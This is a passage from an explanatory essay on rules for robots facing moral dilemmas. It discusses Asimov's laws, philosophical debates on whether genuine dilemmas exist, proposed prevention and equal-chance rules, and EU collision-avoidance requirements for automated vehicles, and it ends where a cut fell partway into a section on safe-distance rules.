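# Rules for robots that prevent moral dilemmas and settle the unavoidable ones fairly

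## Asimov's laws, moral dilemmas and the two proposed rules

The laws of robotics are three short rules that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised in the 1940s for the robots in his stories. They were a plot device, but engineers, philosophers and lawmakers have debated them ever since. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) credits Asimov with establishing that robots should have governing principles at all. In *An Extension of Asimov's Robotics Laws* (2017), Nagler, van den Hoven and Helbing proposed to extend the laws, and asked how autonomous systems should decide when they face ethical dilemmas and what is required of humans.

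Two proposed rules would add to Asimov's laws. The prevention rule requires people and robots to keep moral dilemmas from arising as far as they can. The equal-opportunity rule covers dilemmas that arise anyway, and requires that everyone at risk count equally when harm to someone is unavoidable. The argument for adding these rules starts from a weakness in the laws that Asimov himself used for drama.

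### How the laws come into conflict

Asimov's three laws are ranked by priority. The First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being or letting one come to harm by failing to act. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

Asimov's laws first appeared in "Runaround", a 1942 short story set on Mercury. As an article in The Conversation recounts, two human explorers send a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch selenium. A toxic gas near the selenium threatens to destroy the robot, so it retreats. Once the danger fades, it follows the order again and goes back, and it ends up walking in circles.

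This should not happen, since the Second Law outranks the Third. Asimov explains in the story that the laws act like forces of varying strength. Speedy is an expensive model with an unusually strong Third Law, and the human gave the order casually, so the two forces balance at a certain distance from the gas. The explorers use the First Law to break the loop, by putting human life in a danger that only Speedy can end.

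A stricter ranking of the laws would solve Speedy's problem. If the Second Law always overrode the Third, the robot would fetch the selenium or be destroyed trying. But ranking the laws can't resolve a conflict within a single law. Suppose two people are drowning and a rescue robot can reach either of them but not both. Whichever person it swims to, it leaves the other to come to harm, and the First Law forbids that equally for each of them.

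The two halves of the First Law can also conflict. The Conversation gives the case of a military drone that kills attackers to save its controller's fellow citizens. The drone follows the law by protecting the citizens but breaks it by injuring the attackers. Holding its fire would also break the law, because it would allow the citizens to be harmed.

### What makes a situation a moral dilemma

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, an agent is in a dilemma when they ought to do each of two actions and can do either, but cannot do both. The dilemma is genuine only if neither duty overrides the other. In an example from Plato, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind and wants it back. The borrower's duty to return the weapon conflicts with his duty to protect people from harm. Almost everyone agrees that the duty to protect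 overrides the duty to return the weapon, which he can do later, so this is not a genuine dilemma.

In that example two different duties conflict, as they do in a harder one from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student in wartime France is torn between joining the fight against Germany and staying with his mother, who has no other consolation in life. In the drowning case, by contrast, the same duty is owed to two people. The literature calls such dilemmas symmetrical. The standard example comes from the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and tells her that both will die if she refuses.

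The difference matters for robot rules because ranking duties, as Asimov did, can help only when different duties conflict. Even then, a fixed order gets some cases wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but the harm may be slight and the promise important. A ranking can't resolve symmetrical dilemmas at all, because no principle can override itself.

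Whether genuine dilemmas exist at all is a matter of dispute, and part of the dispute is about logic. Write O(A) for "the agent ought to do A" and C(A) for "the agent can do A". A dilemma then consists of three statements: O(A), O(B), and not-C(A and B). Add two principles that look harmless:

- "Ought" implies "can": if O(A), then C(A).
- Agglomeration: if O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B).

Agglomeration implies that the agent ought to do A and B together. The other principle then implies that the agent can do both, which contradicts the third statement. So anyone who believes in dilemmas has to give up one of the two principles, and anyone who keeps both has to hold that every apparent dilemma has an answer. A second derivation reaches a similar result from premises that are harder to reject. If doing B rules out doing A, then a duty to do B implies a duty not to do A. Since the agent also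 has a duty to do A, the agent ought both to do A and not to do it.

A robot's designer does not have to settle this, but can use the reply that opponents of dilemmas make about symmetrical cases. They hold that the duty is disjunctive, meaning that the rescuer must save one person or the other. Few of us would tell a rescuer who had pulled one of two swimmers from the water that this was wrong. On this view the robot has no reason to stall, since either rescue satisfies its duty. The view leaves open which swimmer to save, and software will always pick one somehow. If the programmer gives the choice no thought, the software may pick whichever person the camera registered first. The equal-opportunity rule governs this choice.

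*Moral Dilemmas* (2002), an older version of the encyclopedia's entry, separates obligation dilemmas, in which more than one possible action is a duty, from prohibition dilemmas, in which every possible action is forbidden. Some philosophers find the disjunctive reply, "do one or the other", much more plausible for obligation dilemmas than for prohibition dilemmas. The drowning case is an obligation dilemma, because there are two good deeds and only time for one. A car that can no longer stop, and has a person in each path it could still take, faces a prohibition dilemma. The debate about robots mostly concerns cases like the car's, so from here on "moral dilemma" will usually mean a situation in which every available action harms someone.

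Many situations that feel like dilemmas are cases of ignorance. Some readers of Sartre think the student's only trouble is that he cannot foresee the consequences. They think he should go if he knew he would make a real difference to the war, and stay if he knew he would not. The 2002 entry calls a conflict epistemic when one duty takes priority but the agent cannot tell which, and ontological when neither takes priority, however much the agent knows. Everybody accepts that epistemic conflicts exist, and being unable to tell which duty takes priority in an example does not show that neither does.

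This distinction matters in practice for robots. A car whose sensors cannot tell a child from a plastic bag needs a better sensor or a lower speed. A programmer who has not worked out whether passengers may bear more risk than pedestrians has a moral question to think through. A right answer may still exist in both cases, and a rule for unavoidable dilemmas would be a poor substitute for trying to find it.

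Dilemmas also differ in whether the person facing them is at fault. A person who knowingly makes two conflicting promises has created the dilemma, whereas someone else forced Sophie's on her. Some philosophers who otherwise reject dilemmas accept self-imposed ones, because these arise only after someone has broken a moral rule and so don't show a flaw in the theory. When a delivery robot enters a crowded crossing too fast to stop, its operators or designers have created the dilemma, and a duty to prevent dilemmas has the most scope in such cases.

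The most famous test case is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* dates the modern form to 1967. Quartz's *The problem with the trolley problem* traces it to a paper on abortion by the English philosopher Philippa Foot, who wanted to know whether intentionally harming someone is morally equivalent to allowing harm.

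### The proposal and its wording

Rules can be consistent and still produce dilemmas. The philosopher Ruth Marcus, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. Asimov's laws are consistent in this sense, since we can imagine a world where no two people ever need rescuing at once. The robot at the waterside still faces a dilemma, but Marcus's definition suggests that one could change the circumstances as well as the rules, as the prevention rule does.

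The preprint of the 2017 paper is dated 22 August. According to the publisher's page, the paper was republished in 2019 as a chapter in a book Helbing edited. In October 2017 the same three authors published *Ethics for Times of Crisis*, an essay on the blog of the FuturICT research initiative. The essay starts with self-driving cars, but they saw a "far bigger problem" in what autonomous systems would do in a world without enough resources for everyone. They feared that a machine might one day use a score of each person's worth to decide who survives, and they believed China was testing such a "Citizen Score" in other areas of life.

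Their answer has three steps. First, humanity has an obligation to prevent dilemmas, which they define as choices in which one cannot satisfy all moral norms at once. Second, if a dilemma occurs anyway, there is an obligation to transform it, where possible, into a situation in which one can satisfy more of those norms. Third, if the dilemma remains, the decision should be random, with the same weight for each person. The later, shorter statements omit the second step, which is a pity because much of what a machine can do in the last second before a collision seems to belong there. For example, a car transforms its dilemma if it brakes hard and sounds its horn so that one of two pedestrians can jump clear.

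The definition is also loose. Under it, Plato's borrowed weapon counts as a dilemma, even though nobody would choose at random between arming a madman and protecting his neighbours. The random step makes sense only after someone has removed the conflicts in which one duty plainly overrides the other.

In 2018 Nagler and Helbing restated the idea in a comment on the Moral Machine experiment, an international survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. They wrote that people must make "all reasonable efforts" to reduce moral dilemmas instead of just managing them. For autonomous systems, they invoked a principle of fairness that "suggests to randomize decisions, giving everyone the same weight".

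The numbered rules date from *Ethisch sterben lassen* (roughly, "Letting people die ethically"), an article by Helbing and Peter Seele, a professor of business ethics in Lugano, printed in the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* on 23 March 2020. Helbing and Seele (2020) list four of Asimov's laws rather than three, starting with the Zeroth Law, which Asimov added later to protect humanity as a whole, so their own two rules are numbers 5 and 6. *Ethical challenges in the age of digitisation* (2020), published by Seele's university, USI, summarises these two rules in English. It says that people and robots alike must "do everything possible to minimise the arising of ethical dilemmas", and that for any dilemma that remains, "the principle of equal opportunities should be applied".

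The 2018 comment calls for all reasonable efforts to avoid dilemmas, while the 2020 rule calls for everything possible. This small difference in wording matters because a car that did everything possible would never drive. The 2020 rule therefore also needs a standard of reasonableness, which raises the question of who sets it.

The German text of rule 6 is also broader than the English summary. It covers all situations where not every wish can be fulfilled at once, including conflicts over resources and goals as well as ethical dilemmas. Read literally, it would cover two patients who need the same hospital bed, and two members of a household who want the same robot at the same hour. However, rule 6 applies only after all efforts to satisfy rules 1 to 5 have failed, so it is a fallback for cases that the ranking cannot settle, such as the two swimmers.

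The German word for equal opportunity, *Chancengleichheit*, literally means "equality of chances", and Helbing and Seele explicitly say that the principle introduces an element of chance, so that anyone may benefit or be harmed. They welcome this because it avoids calculating what each life is worth. In English, "equal opportunities" is more likely to suggest fair hiring than a random draw, so someone who reads only the summary could think the rule just forbids discrimination.

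"Giving everyone the same weight" is also unclear when the groups differ in size. Suppose a car must hit either one person or five. A fair coin gives each of the six a one-in-two chance of being spared. If each person instead holds one ticket in a draw, and the winner's whole group is spared, the five have a five-in-six chance and the single person has a one-in-six chance. The draw gives everyone the same weight, even though their chances differ. A rule that always saves the five can also be said to weigh everyone equally, since it counts each person as one. Requiring a random decision rules out this last, utilitarian reading, which the authors reject, but leaves open whether to use the coin or the tickets.

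Helbing and Seele may not want a machine to draw lots at all. *Death By Algorithm?*, their article in The ASEAN Post, written during the Covid-19 pandemic, condemns technologies that kill people autonomously as impermissible under any circumstances and warns that legal rules for such decisions could make the technologies look legitimate. They grant that a fair algorithm might have to decide at random, but immediately add that they do not want people killed "randomly – or at all". They present the random choice as a thought experiment. They argue that if the trolley problem leads to unacceptable answers, people should change the setting, for example by driving more slowly or fitting better brakes.

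The equal-opportunity rule has a strong reading, as an instruction to install a random draw, and a weak one, as an argument for taking prevention seriously. The 2018 comment fits the strong reading, and *Death By Algorithm?* fits the weak one. Both put prevention first, but I don't see how to fully reconcile the two texts.

The same argument connects the rules in nearly every version. If a score decided who lives, people with high scores would be safe and would have little reason to make the world safer for the rest, whereas equal risk gives everyone a reason to reduce it. The authors offer no evidence that people behave this way. The argument is more convincing for a famine or a shortage of hospital beds, which people can see coming, than for a crash so improbable that few drivers think about it. Engineers and road planners are best placed to prevent such crashes, and their own risk is probably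 not what motivates them.

### Whom the rules bind

Asimov's laws bind only robots. According to The Conversation, a human cannot break them, which makes them a strange basis for judging a drone strike that a human controller ordered. Politicians have still borrowed from them. Hedlund and Persson describe a Robot Ethics Charter that the South Korean government drew up in 2007. An official said it would reflect Asimov's laws, but the 2018 revision does not mention them. In 2016 the European Parliament suggested the laws as guiding principles for robots and was strongly criticized for assuming that fictional laws meant for robots could protect humanity.

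By then, alternatives existed that put the duties on people. In 2009, Robin Murphy and David Woods, American researchers who study how humans and robots work together, published three replacement laws, which Robohub reproduces. The first forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to humans as appropriate for their roles. The third requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided control can pass smoothly to others.

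Only the first of these laws has a human as its grammatical subject. The other two are about robots, though the third law's phrase "must be endowed with" is plainly an instruction to whoever equips the robot. In its notice of *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016), *Intelligent Systems* magazine objects that the Murphy and Woods laws, like Asimov's, still assume that a robot can make moral decisions.

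The British principles of robotics go further. Fourteen people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drafted them in 2010 at a meeting of two public research funders, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The group put the principles online in 2011 and formally published them in 2017. In *Principles of robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) first raise the practical objection that no robot can know all the ways a human might come to harm. Their main objection is that Asimov's laws treat robots as people, when the humans who design and use robots must be the real subjects of any law.

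Their five rules follow from that. Nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except for national security. Humans are the responsible agents, and must design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law. Robots are products, so their makers must ensure that they are safe and secure. Makers must not use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users. It should always be possible to find out who is responsible for a robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars. Boden and colleagues hold that one or more humans must answer for a robot that learns, even if a user gets it to do something its designer never foresaw.

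The prevention rule places a duty on "human beings and robots". A reader who accepts the British principles would consider the duty on robots a category mistake, but a harmless one, because "robots must minimise dilemmas" can easily be reworded as "designers must build robots that minimise dilemmas". The robot's share is then whatever its software does while it runs, such as slowing down before a blind corner. "Human beings" covers far more people than those who design, sell and use robots. It has to, because a city that lowers a speed limit may prevent more dilemmas than any vehicle can.

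The equal-opportunity rule, by contrast, addresses a case that the five British principles leave open. A designer could follow all five and still not know what a car should do when every available path would hit someone. The two-rule proposal offers an answer, though an ambiguous one. Its German and English wordings both state that the principle "should be applied", but not by whom. The car might apply it in the last half second, a programmer might have applied it years earlier, or a legislature might have imposed it on both. On the view of Boden and colleagues, if a car drew lots and somebody died, responsibility would lie with people rather than the machine, including whoever had decided to build the draw into it.

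## Is there a duty to prevent moral dilemmas?

The idea behind the prevention rule appeared in moral philosophy long before anyone applied it to robots. In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that dilemmas are real, that a sound moral code can produce them, and that people who live by such a code also have a duty to make them rare. About thirty years later, Jeroen van den Hoven worked with two colleagues to turn this duty into a principle for engineers. He later co-wrote the 2017 proposal on Asimov's laws.

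### Marcus's second-order principle

Suppose a doctor has two patients who need her equally, and time to save only one. Greenspan (1983) uses this case to summarise Marcus's position that the doctor ought to save each of them, and that her trouble is more than uncertainty about which to choose. Marcus did not think the conflict showed a fault in the doctor's moral code, though many philosophers would. The doctor's rules are consistent in Marcus's sense because the two patients might have fallen ill in different weeks, and she could then have saved both.

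Marcus compares such a code to a simple card game in which two players each turn up a card. One rule is that black beats red, and another is that high beats low. When a black two meets a red ace, both rules apply and they give different winners. A game could still finish without a conflict if no black card happened to meet a higher red one, though this is very unlikely with an ordinary shuffled pack. But removing every black card below nine and every red card above nine would prevent any conflict without changing the rules.

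The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that consistency of this kind does not help a person already in a dilemma. Its example is a defence lawyer who must keep her client's secrets but also tell the court if the client commits perjury. She could do both in a world where clients never lied under oath, but that does not help her once her client has lied.

Marcus proposed that people ought to act so that, whenever they ought to do each of two things, they can do both. This principle is second-order, a duty about other duties, and it applies to institutions as well as private lives. The lawyer could warn her client at their first meeting about what she would have to reveal, and her profession could rewrite one of the two rules, but she can't use the principle to decide what to do after the perjury.

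Marcus also called the principle regulative, meaning that it sets an aim people may approach without reaching. The duty holds even though nobody can foresee every conflict, because the second-order "ought" does not imply "can". This helps reconcile the two wordings of the prevention rule, "everything possible" and "all reasonable efforts". An engineer can aim for a world without dilemmas and still deserve blame only for failing to make a reasonable effort.

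People have a motive to follow the principle because even a justified choice in a dilemma leaves a duty unmet and brings guilt or regret. Philosophers call both the unmet duty and these feelings moral residue. Marcus thought guilt would be appropriate whichever patient the doctor saved, and she took this as evidence that dilemmas are real.

Opponents reply that guilt is appropriate only if the doctor did something wrong, and whether she did is the point in dispute. Perhaps she should feel regret instead, like an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic. People also feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver, Bill, who is keeping to the speed limit and has the right of way when a seven-year-old on a sled skids under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen the boy coming. He still feels guilty,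 and most of us would think it odd if he didn't.

So residue is weak evidence that dilemmas exist. It can motivate prevention whether or not they do, since Bill's regret would be reason enough for him to ask the village to close the sledding street to cars when it snows. A car's software will not become more careful after such an accident unless somebody rewrites it, so the people who build and run robots need to have that motive.

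### Moral overload

In *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012) start from the economist Timur Kuran's definition of moral overload. A person has a set of options and a set of values, each value with a threshold that an acceptable option must reach. The options that reach every threshold make up the moral opportunity set. If that set is empty, the person is morally overloaded and will violate some value whatever they do.

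Kuran listed ways people cope. They make up for the failure later, talk themselves out of the conflict, avoid the choice, or revise their values. Van den Hoven and colleagues noticed that this list leaves out changing the world so that new options become available, which is part of an engineer's job.

With O for "ought" and C for "can", as before, their version of Marcus's principle is:

O( (O(A) and O(B)) → C(A and B) )

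The part inside the outer brackets is an ordinary conditional: if the agent ought to do A and ought to do B, then the agent can do both. This conditional is false exactly when the agent faces a dilemma, because the agent then has both duties but cannot fulfil them together. The O at the front means that the agent ought to make the conditional true, so an agent who finds that duties A and B exclude each other ought to make it possible to do both.

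A shorter version, O(O(A) → C(A)), covers a single duty that someone lacks the means to fulfil. *What Do We Have to Lose?* (2019) gives the example of Jaap, who believes he must attend a protest in the United States but cannot afford the flight. Van den Hoven and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent. The short version follows from the long one if B is the same action as A. Deriving the long version from the short one requires the agglomeration principle, which merges two duties into one. They therefore keep agglomeration and give up "ought implies can", at least where "can" means "can with the tools at hand". They argue that a duty does not lapse just because nobody can fulfil it with bare hands, or with only the left thumb.

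Their simplest example is a baby monitor. New neighbours have invited you to a house-warming party, and you feel obliged to go (A). You must also look after your baby (B), and there is no babysitter. A baby monitor lets you do both, which was impossible in ancient Greece. Two invented thresholds, one for each value, help illustrate how the set of options grows. You should spend at least an hour at the party and never take more than two minutes to notice that the baby is crying.

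| Option | Time at the party | Longest delay in noticing a cry | Reaches both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | none | seconds | no |
| Go for two hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | no |
| Go, and run home every 15 minutes | over an hour | about 15 minutes | no |
| Go, with a baby monitor | 2 hours | seconds | yes |

A parent without the monitor can choose only from the first three rows, so the moral opportunity set is empty. The monitor adds a fourth row, which gives the set a member without changing either value.

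A baby monitor may not resolve the dilemma, because a parent next door can hear the baby but cannot reach the cot as fast as a parent in the next room. If looking after a baby includes being able to pull it out of a fire, the monitor does not meet the old threshold, and the parent who relies on it has tacitly accepted a lower one. The same doubt applies to the paper's more serious examples. Smart security cameras are meant to keep a street safe while restricting who sees the footage, and precision weapons are meant to destroy a target while sparing civilians. Van den Hoven and colleagues add that whether such weapons work as promised "needs to be established independently". Anyone who says that a design has resolved a dilemma should first have to state the thresholds.

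### If no dilemma is genuine

In the Tanner Lecture *Moral Conflicts*, the philosopher R. M. Hare mentions a notice outside a Yorkshire church: "If you have conflicting duties, one of them isn't your duty." Many moral philosophers have thought roughly the same. If they are right, it is unclear what a duty to prevent dilemmas could be about.

Alan Donagan held that moral rules are absolute but contain unstated conditions, so they do not conflict when properly understood. He made one exception, for conflicts that people create themselves, such as the two incompatible promises. Marcus's principle would therefore still have a limited role in Donagan's view, as a reason not to make the second promise.

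*A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) implies that there are no dilemmas for such a duty to prevent. Sayre-McCord argues that it is unfair to demand the impossible and then blame people for failing. Any moral theory that allows dilemmas but accepts that such demands are unfair has what he calls a fairer counterpart, which is the same theory with one exception clause. Where the original requires both A and B, and nobody could do both, the counterpart requires only "A or B". The counterpart is better by the original theory's own standards. It contains no dilemmas, so it treats Sophie as a victim who did nothing wrong.

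One could object that this shows only what a better morality would look like. Two people might work out what their country's law is and then agree on a fairer set of laws, but they would have no reason to change their account of the existing law. Sayre-McCord replies that morality differs from law here, because finding a fairer set of principles is evidence that the earlier set was never the true one. That step is the most open to doubt. He also accepts that the argument fails against theories whose basic principles strictly entail a conflict, and he is torn on whether a system of principles can be fair or unfair at all.

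If the argument works, the formula is too easy to satisfy. Where no dilemmas exist, the conditional inside the brackets is always true, so everyone satisfies the principle automatically, even a manufacturer that sells robots without brakes.

Weakening the duties inside the brackets repairs the principle. W. D. Ross, who also denied that real duties conflict, spoke of prima facie duties, which hold unless something weightier overrides them. These can conflict, as when a rescuer with two swimmers in the water has a prima facie duty to each. On Sayre-McCord's view, the reasons for saving the second swimmer remain after the rescuer saves the first, and they justify regret and perhaps an apology. The principle can therefore require people to arrange things so that they can meet all their prima facie duties. The reason for it is then that a person has drowned, which is a better reason than the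 earlier one, that the rescuer inevitably does wrong.

A designer can also avoid taking sides on whether genuine dilemmas exist. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, defends a third position, which treats the denial of genuine dilemmas as a guide to deliberation rather than a claim that none exist. On this view, people in an apparent dilemma should think as though it had a solution. This is good working advice for engineers, because someone who accepts too early that two requirements conflict will stop looking for a design that meets both.

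### False dilemmas in the pandemic

According to *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven, 2021), many governments stopped looking for other options in 2020. Officials and companies presented smartphone tracking as a choice between privacy and health, or between privacy and a working economy. Such a dilemma is false if people don't have to choose one or the other, or if nobody has offered evidence that they must.

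Contact-tracing apps are the best example. Norway, Lithuania and Germany dropped apps that gathered data centrally over privacy concerns. Other European apps used Bluetooth to warn people that they had been close to someone infected, collected very little data, and stored none of it centrally. More people adopted these apps. So developers did not have to choose between warning users and keeping their movements private from the state.

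The dilemma was not wholly false. Governments also wanted the data for research on how the disease spread, and an app that collects very little gives researchers little to work with. Uptake also doesn't show that an app works, and Ishmaev and colleagues themselves complain that states introduced such tools without evidence of effectiveness. Their case supports a modest rule that whoever calls a conflict unavoidable should show which alternatives they tried. They think trolley problems discourage the search for alternatives, because whoever sets the puzzle has already fixed the options. A robot's designer can still change the options, at least at the start of a project.

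### What should be minimised?

Under the formula, a situation either is a dilemma or isn't. But real designs make dilemmas rarer or less serious, so a designer needs to know what to measure. Ishmaev and colleagues want technology to offer options that "reduce the number and likelihood of tragic choices". Van den Hoven and colleagues point out that overload can decrease even when the moral opportunity set stays empty. In the party example, a parent who runs home every five minutes instead of every fifteen still misses the two-minute threshold, but by less.

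These measures can rank designs differently. Over a million trips, one design for a delivery robot might face ten dilemmas that each end in a broken wrist, while another faces two that each end in a death. The second design ranks higher under a rule that only counts dilemmas, even though it leads to two deaths.

The number of dilemmas can also rise while the probability of one on any given trip falls. Suppose that a redesign halves the chance of a dilemma from four per million trips to two, and that the safer robot's popularity raises the number of trips from one million a year to three million. Dilemmas then increase from four a year to six. Whether this is bad depends on what the extra trips replace. If they replace trips by vans that would have caused twenty dilemmas a year, the city is much better off.

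Risk, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, handles both examples, but it also reveals an awkward feature of the prevention rule. Most collisions involve no dilemma, because the vehicle had a harmless option and missed it. Suppose a manufacturer can afford either a measure that prevents one unavoidable collision a year or a measure that prevents ten avoidable ones, all equally severe. Taken literally, the prevention rule favours preventing the one, which is probably not what anybody wants.

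The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom van den Hoven and colleagues quote, gives a reason not to put preventing dilemmas first. He holds that, apart from the harm to others, a dilemma is bad because of its effect on the agent's state of mind, and that giving this effect priority would be "tantamount to an abdication of morality". He is criticising people who would relax their moral code to spare themselves dilemmas, but his point applies even more strongly to a machine that feels no guilt. For physical harm, it is therefore sensible to reduce total risk, whether or not a dilemma is involved. If two designs are about equally safe, the one that forces fewer choices between victims could be preferred, since each such choice gives someone the power to favour one victim over another.

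Conflicts such as privacy against safety remain, because multiplying probability by severity doesn't give the two values a common unit. Van den Hoven and colleagues say that some values cannot be traded off against each other, just as no sum of money makes up for the loss of a friend. In these cases, setting a threshold for each value is more useful than calculating a total. A designer can then ask whether any option meets both thresholds and, if none does, how far short the best one falls.

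Counting dilemmas robot by robot also misses conflicts between robots. Suppose two rescue robots share one charging point. Each ought to recharge and go to its own victim, and each could do so if it were alone. Neither faces a dilemma in the usual sense, yet they cannot both succeed. Philosophers call such cases interpersonal conflicts, and Erin Taylor has argued that a moral theory should minimize them. A manufacturer that tests one robot at a time would never find this conflict, and only someone with authority over the whole site can install a second charger or decide which robot goes first.

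### Building no robots, or better ones

The easiest way to obey the prevention rule might be to build no robots, and the formula seems to allow this. A conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so people can satisfy the principle either by making it possible to fulfill both duties or by avoiding or dropping one of them. Avoiding a duty is sometimes innocent, as when someone declines to make a second promise. But a company would be cheating if it removed many of its conflicts by deciding that the safety of pedestrians was no longer its concern, and Hansson's objection to weakening a moral code applies directly to that.

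Kuran calls avoiding choices "escape". Van den Hoven and colleagues accept that escape may be right, but say it can also amount to neglecting one's responsibilities. Whether it does depends on who faces the problem when the robot is absent. If a town cancels its rescue robot, the two swimmers are still in the water. Either a human lifeguard now faces the dilemma, or nobody does and both swimmers drown. The prevention rule applies to people as well as robots, so passing the dilemma to a lifeguard does not prevent it. If nobody faces it, the town has prevented the dilemma only by allowing a worse outcome.

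The objection has more force against robots that do something new and unneeded, such as a machine that carries snacks along a hospital corridor full of patients on walking frames. Without the machine there would be no dilemma and hardly any loss, so under the rule, the hospital should not buy it. Since that seems to be the right answer, the example is not an argument against the rule.

Making robots more capable can create moral dilemmas. A robot that cannot swim has no duty to rescue either of two drowning swimmers. If it learns to swim but can save only one of them, it faces a dilemma, though one person dies instead of two. Similarly, a car that can only brake in its lane never has to choose whom to hit, but one that can also swerve sometimes will.

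Van den Hoven and colleagues give examples of this outside robotics. Prenatal tests gave parents a choice about abortion that they had never faced. Nuclear power cut greenhouse gas emissions but left waste that will endanger people for thousands of years, and so created a conflict with duties to future generations. They leave open whether prenatal tests satisfy their principle. If we strictly count dilemmas, neither the tests nor the swimming robot satisfies it. The swimming robot is a clear improvement if we measure risk instead, which is another reason to prefer that measure.

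Sayre-McCord does not regard a choice among equally needy people as a dilemma if none of them has a particular claim on the chooser, because failing to confer a benefit is not always wrong. On this view, a passing robot that can save only one of several strangers faces no dilemma. But lifeguards owe a rescue to every swimmer on their beach, so a town that made the same robot its lifeguard would create conflicting duties. The town could prevent some of these conflicts by promising no more than the robot can do, or by keeping a second rescuer on duty.

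### Who is at fault when an earlier choice caused the dilemma

Thomas Aquinas held that the only moral dilemmas are self-imposed. Thomas Hill, a modern Kantian, thinks that even a self-imposed predicament must have an answer, because people have a moral duty at each new moment to decide conscientiously and act rightly from then on. Both ideas are useful for robots. If a speeding delivery robot faces a dilemma at a crossing, its operator may be at fault, but that does not settle which way the robot should turn. The people in its path are still owed a good decision.

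A person who causes a dilemma often has to face it too, but in an institution one person can easily cause a dilemma that another has to face. Ishmaev and colleagues observe that governments made dilemmas in the pandemic more likely by cutting health budgets years earlier. A minister who took office in 2020 might have had no chance to prevent the choices that followed. That minister could be blameless for facing them but still answerable for how they went.

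A robot that faces a moral dilemma did not make the earlier choices that led to it. Van den Hoven and colleagues therefore assign engineers a meta-task responsibility, a duty to ensure that they and the people who use their designs can do what they ought to do. For example, a nurse who must watch one patient and fetch medicine for another can do both if a robot fetches the medicine. If she has to supervise the robot throughout the trip, its designer has left her with the same dilemma, and it would be unfair to blame her for leaving the first patient.

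How much blame the designer deserves depends on what they could foresee and how hard it would have been to act on it. Bill, who killed the boy on the sled, could not have foreseen the accident. But a company that runs ten thousand cars can expect that some child will sled into some street this winter, even though it can't say which child or where. Once it has a report of one such accident, it can no longer claim that the next was unforeseeable.

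## Designing vehicles so that fewer collisions are unavoidable

A company that can foresee such an accident can also make it less likely, especially by slowing its cars where a child might appear. Whether a car can stop in time depends on its speed, its brakes and the distance left, so engineers can calculate much of what the prevention rule requires. In 2017 a German ethics commission called for automated cars that prevent dilemmas, and European Union law now contains a formula for part of that task.

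### The European avoidance threshold

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets requirements for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do all the driving under set conditions. One clause forbids these systems from weighing people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable, but much more of the text is about avoiding collisions.

Its most exact requirement covers vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that enter the automated vehicle's path. It relies on the time to collision, which is the number of seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. The system must avoid the collision if, at the moment of entry, this time is above

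v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second. For an ordinary car, the regulation assumes a maximum deceleration β of 6 m/s², a delay ρ of 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and a further time τ of 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force.

The formula comes from the distance a car needs to stop. Braking at full force from speed v takes v²/(2β) metres. Before that, the car covers vρ metres while the system reacts. While the brakes build up, they work at half strength on average, which adds about as much distance as travelling at v for another τ/2 seconds. The threshold is the sum of these distances divided by v. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) it is 1.16 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.41 seconds, and at 30 km/h it is 0.94 seconds. Both values match the regulation's table.

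Suppose a person steps out 12 metres ahead of a car that can only brake in its lane. The same assumptions give these results:

| Speed | Threshold | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 7.9 m | stops 4 m short |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 13.1 m | 13 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s | 19.5 m | 34 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27.3 m | 49 km/h |

The car can stop in time at any speed up to about 38 km/h. Above that, it will hit the person unless it can steer around them. If someone else is standing where it would have to steer, there is a moral dilemma at 50 km/h but not at 30 km/h.

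The threshold applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering the path, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres. When something hides a crossing pedestrian from view, the law is more lenient and requires the system to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The car in the example slows by only 16 km/h. To lose 20 km/h within the 12 metres, it would have to brake at about 7.2 m/s² or approach more slowly.

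The value of β also implies a choice between groups of people. If a vehicle carries standing or unbelted passengers and another vehicle cuts in, the regulation assumes braking at only 2.4 m/s², presumably because harder braking could throw them to the floor. The threshold at 50 km/h then rises from 1.41 to 3.05 seconds. But if a pedestrian or cyclist is in the way, β returns to 6. Passengers must therefore risk a fall to protect a pedestrian or cyclist, but not to protect the people in another vehicle. That seems defensible because a car body protects its occupants, but it is still a moral decision that officials made long before any collision.

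### Keeping a safe distance

The threshold covers what a car must do once someone is in its path. Safe-distance rules limit how close it may get beforehand. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the Israeli company Mobileye published in 2017. For a car that follows another, the calculation goes like this:

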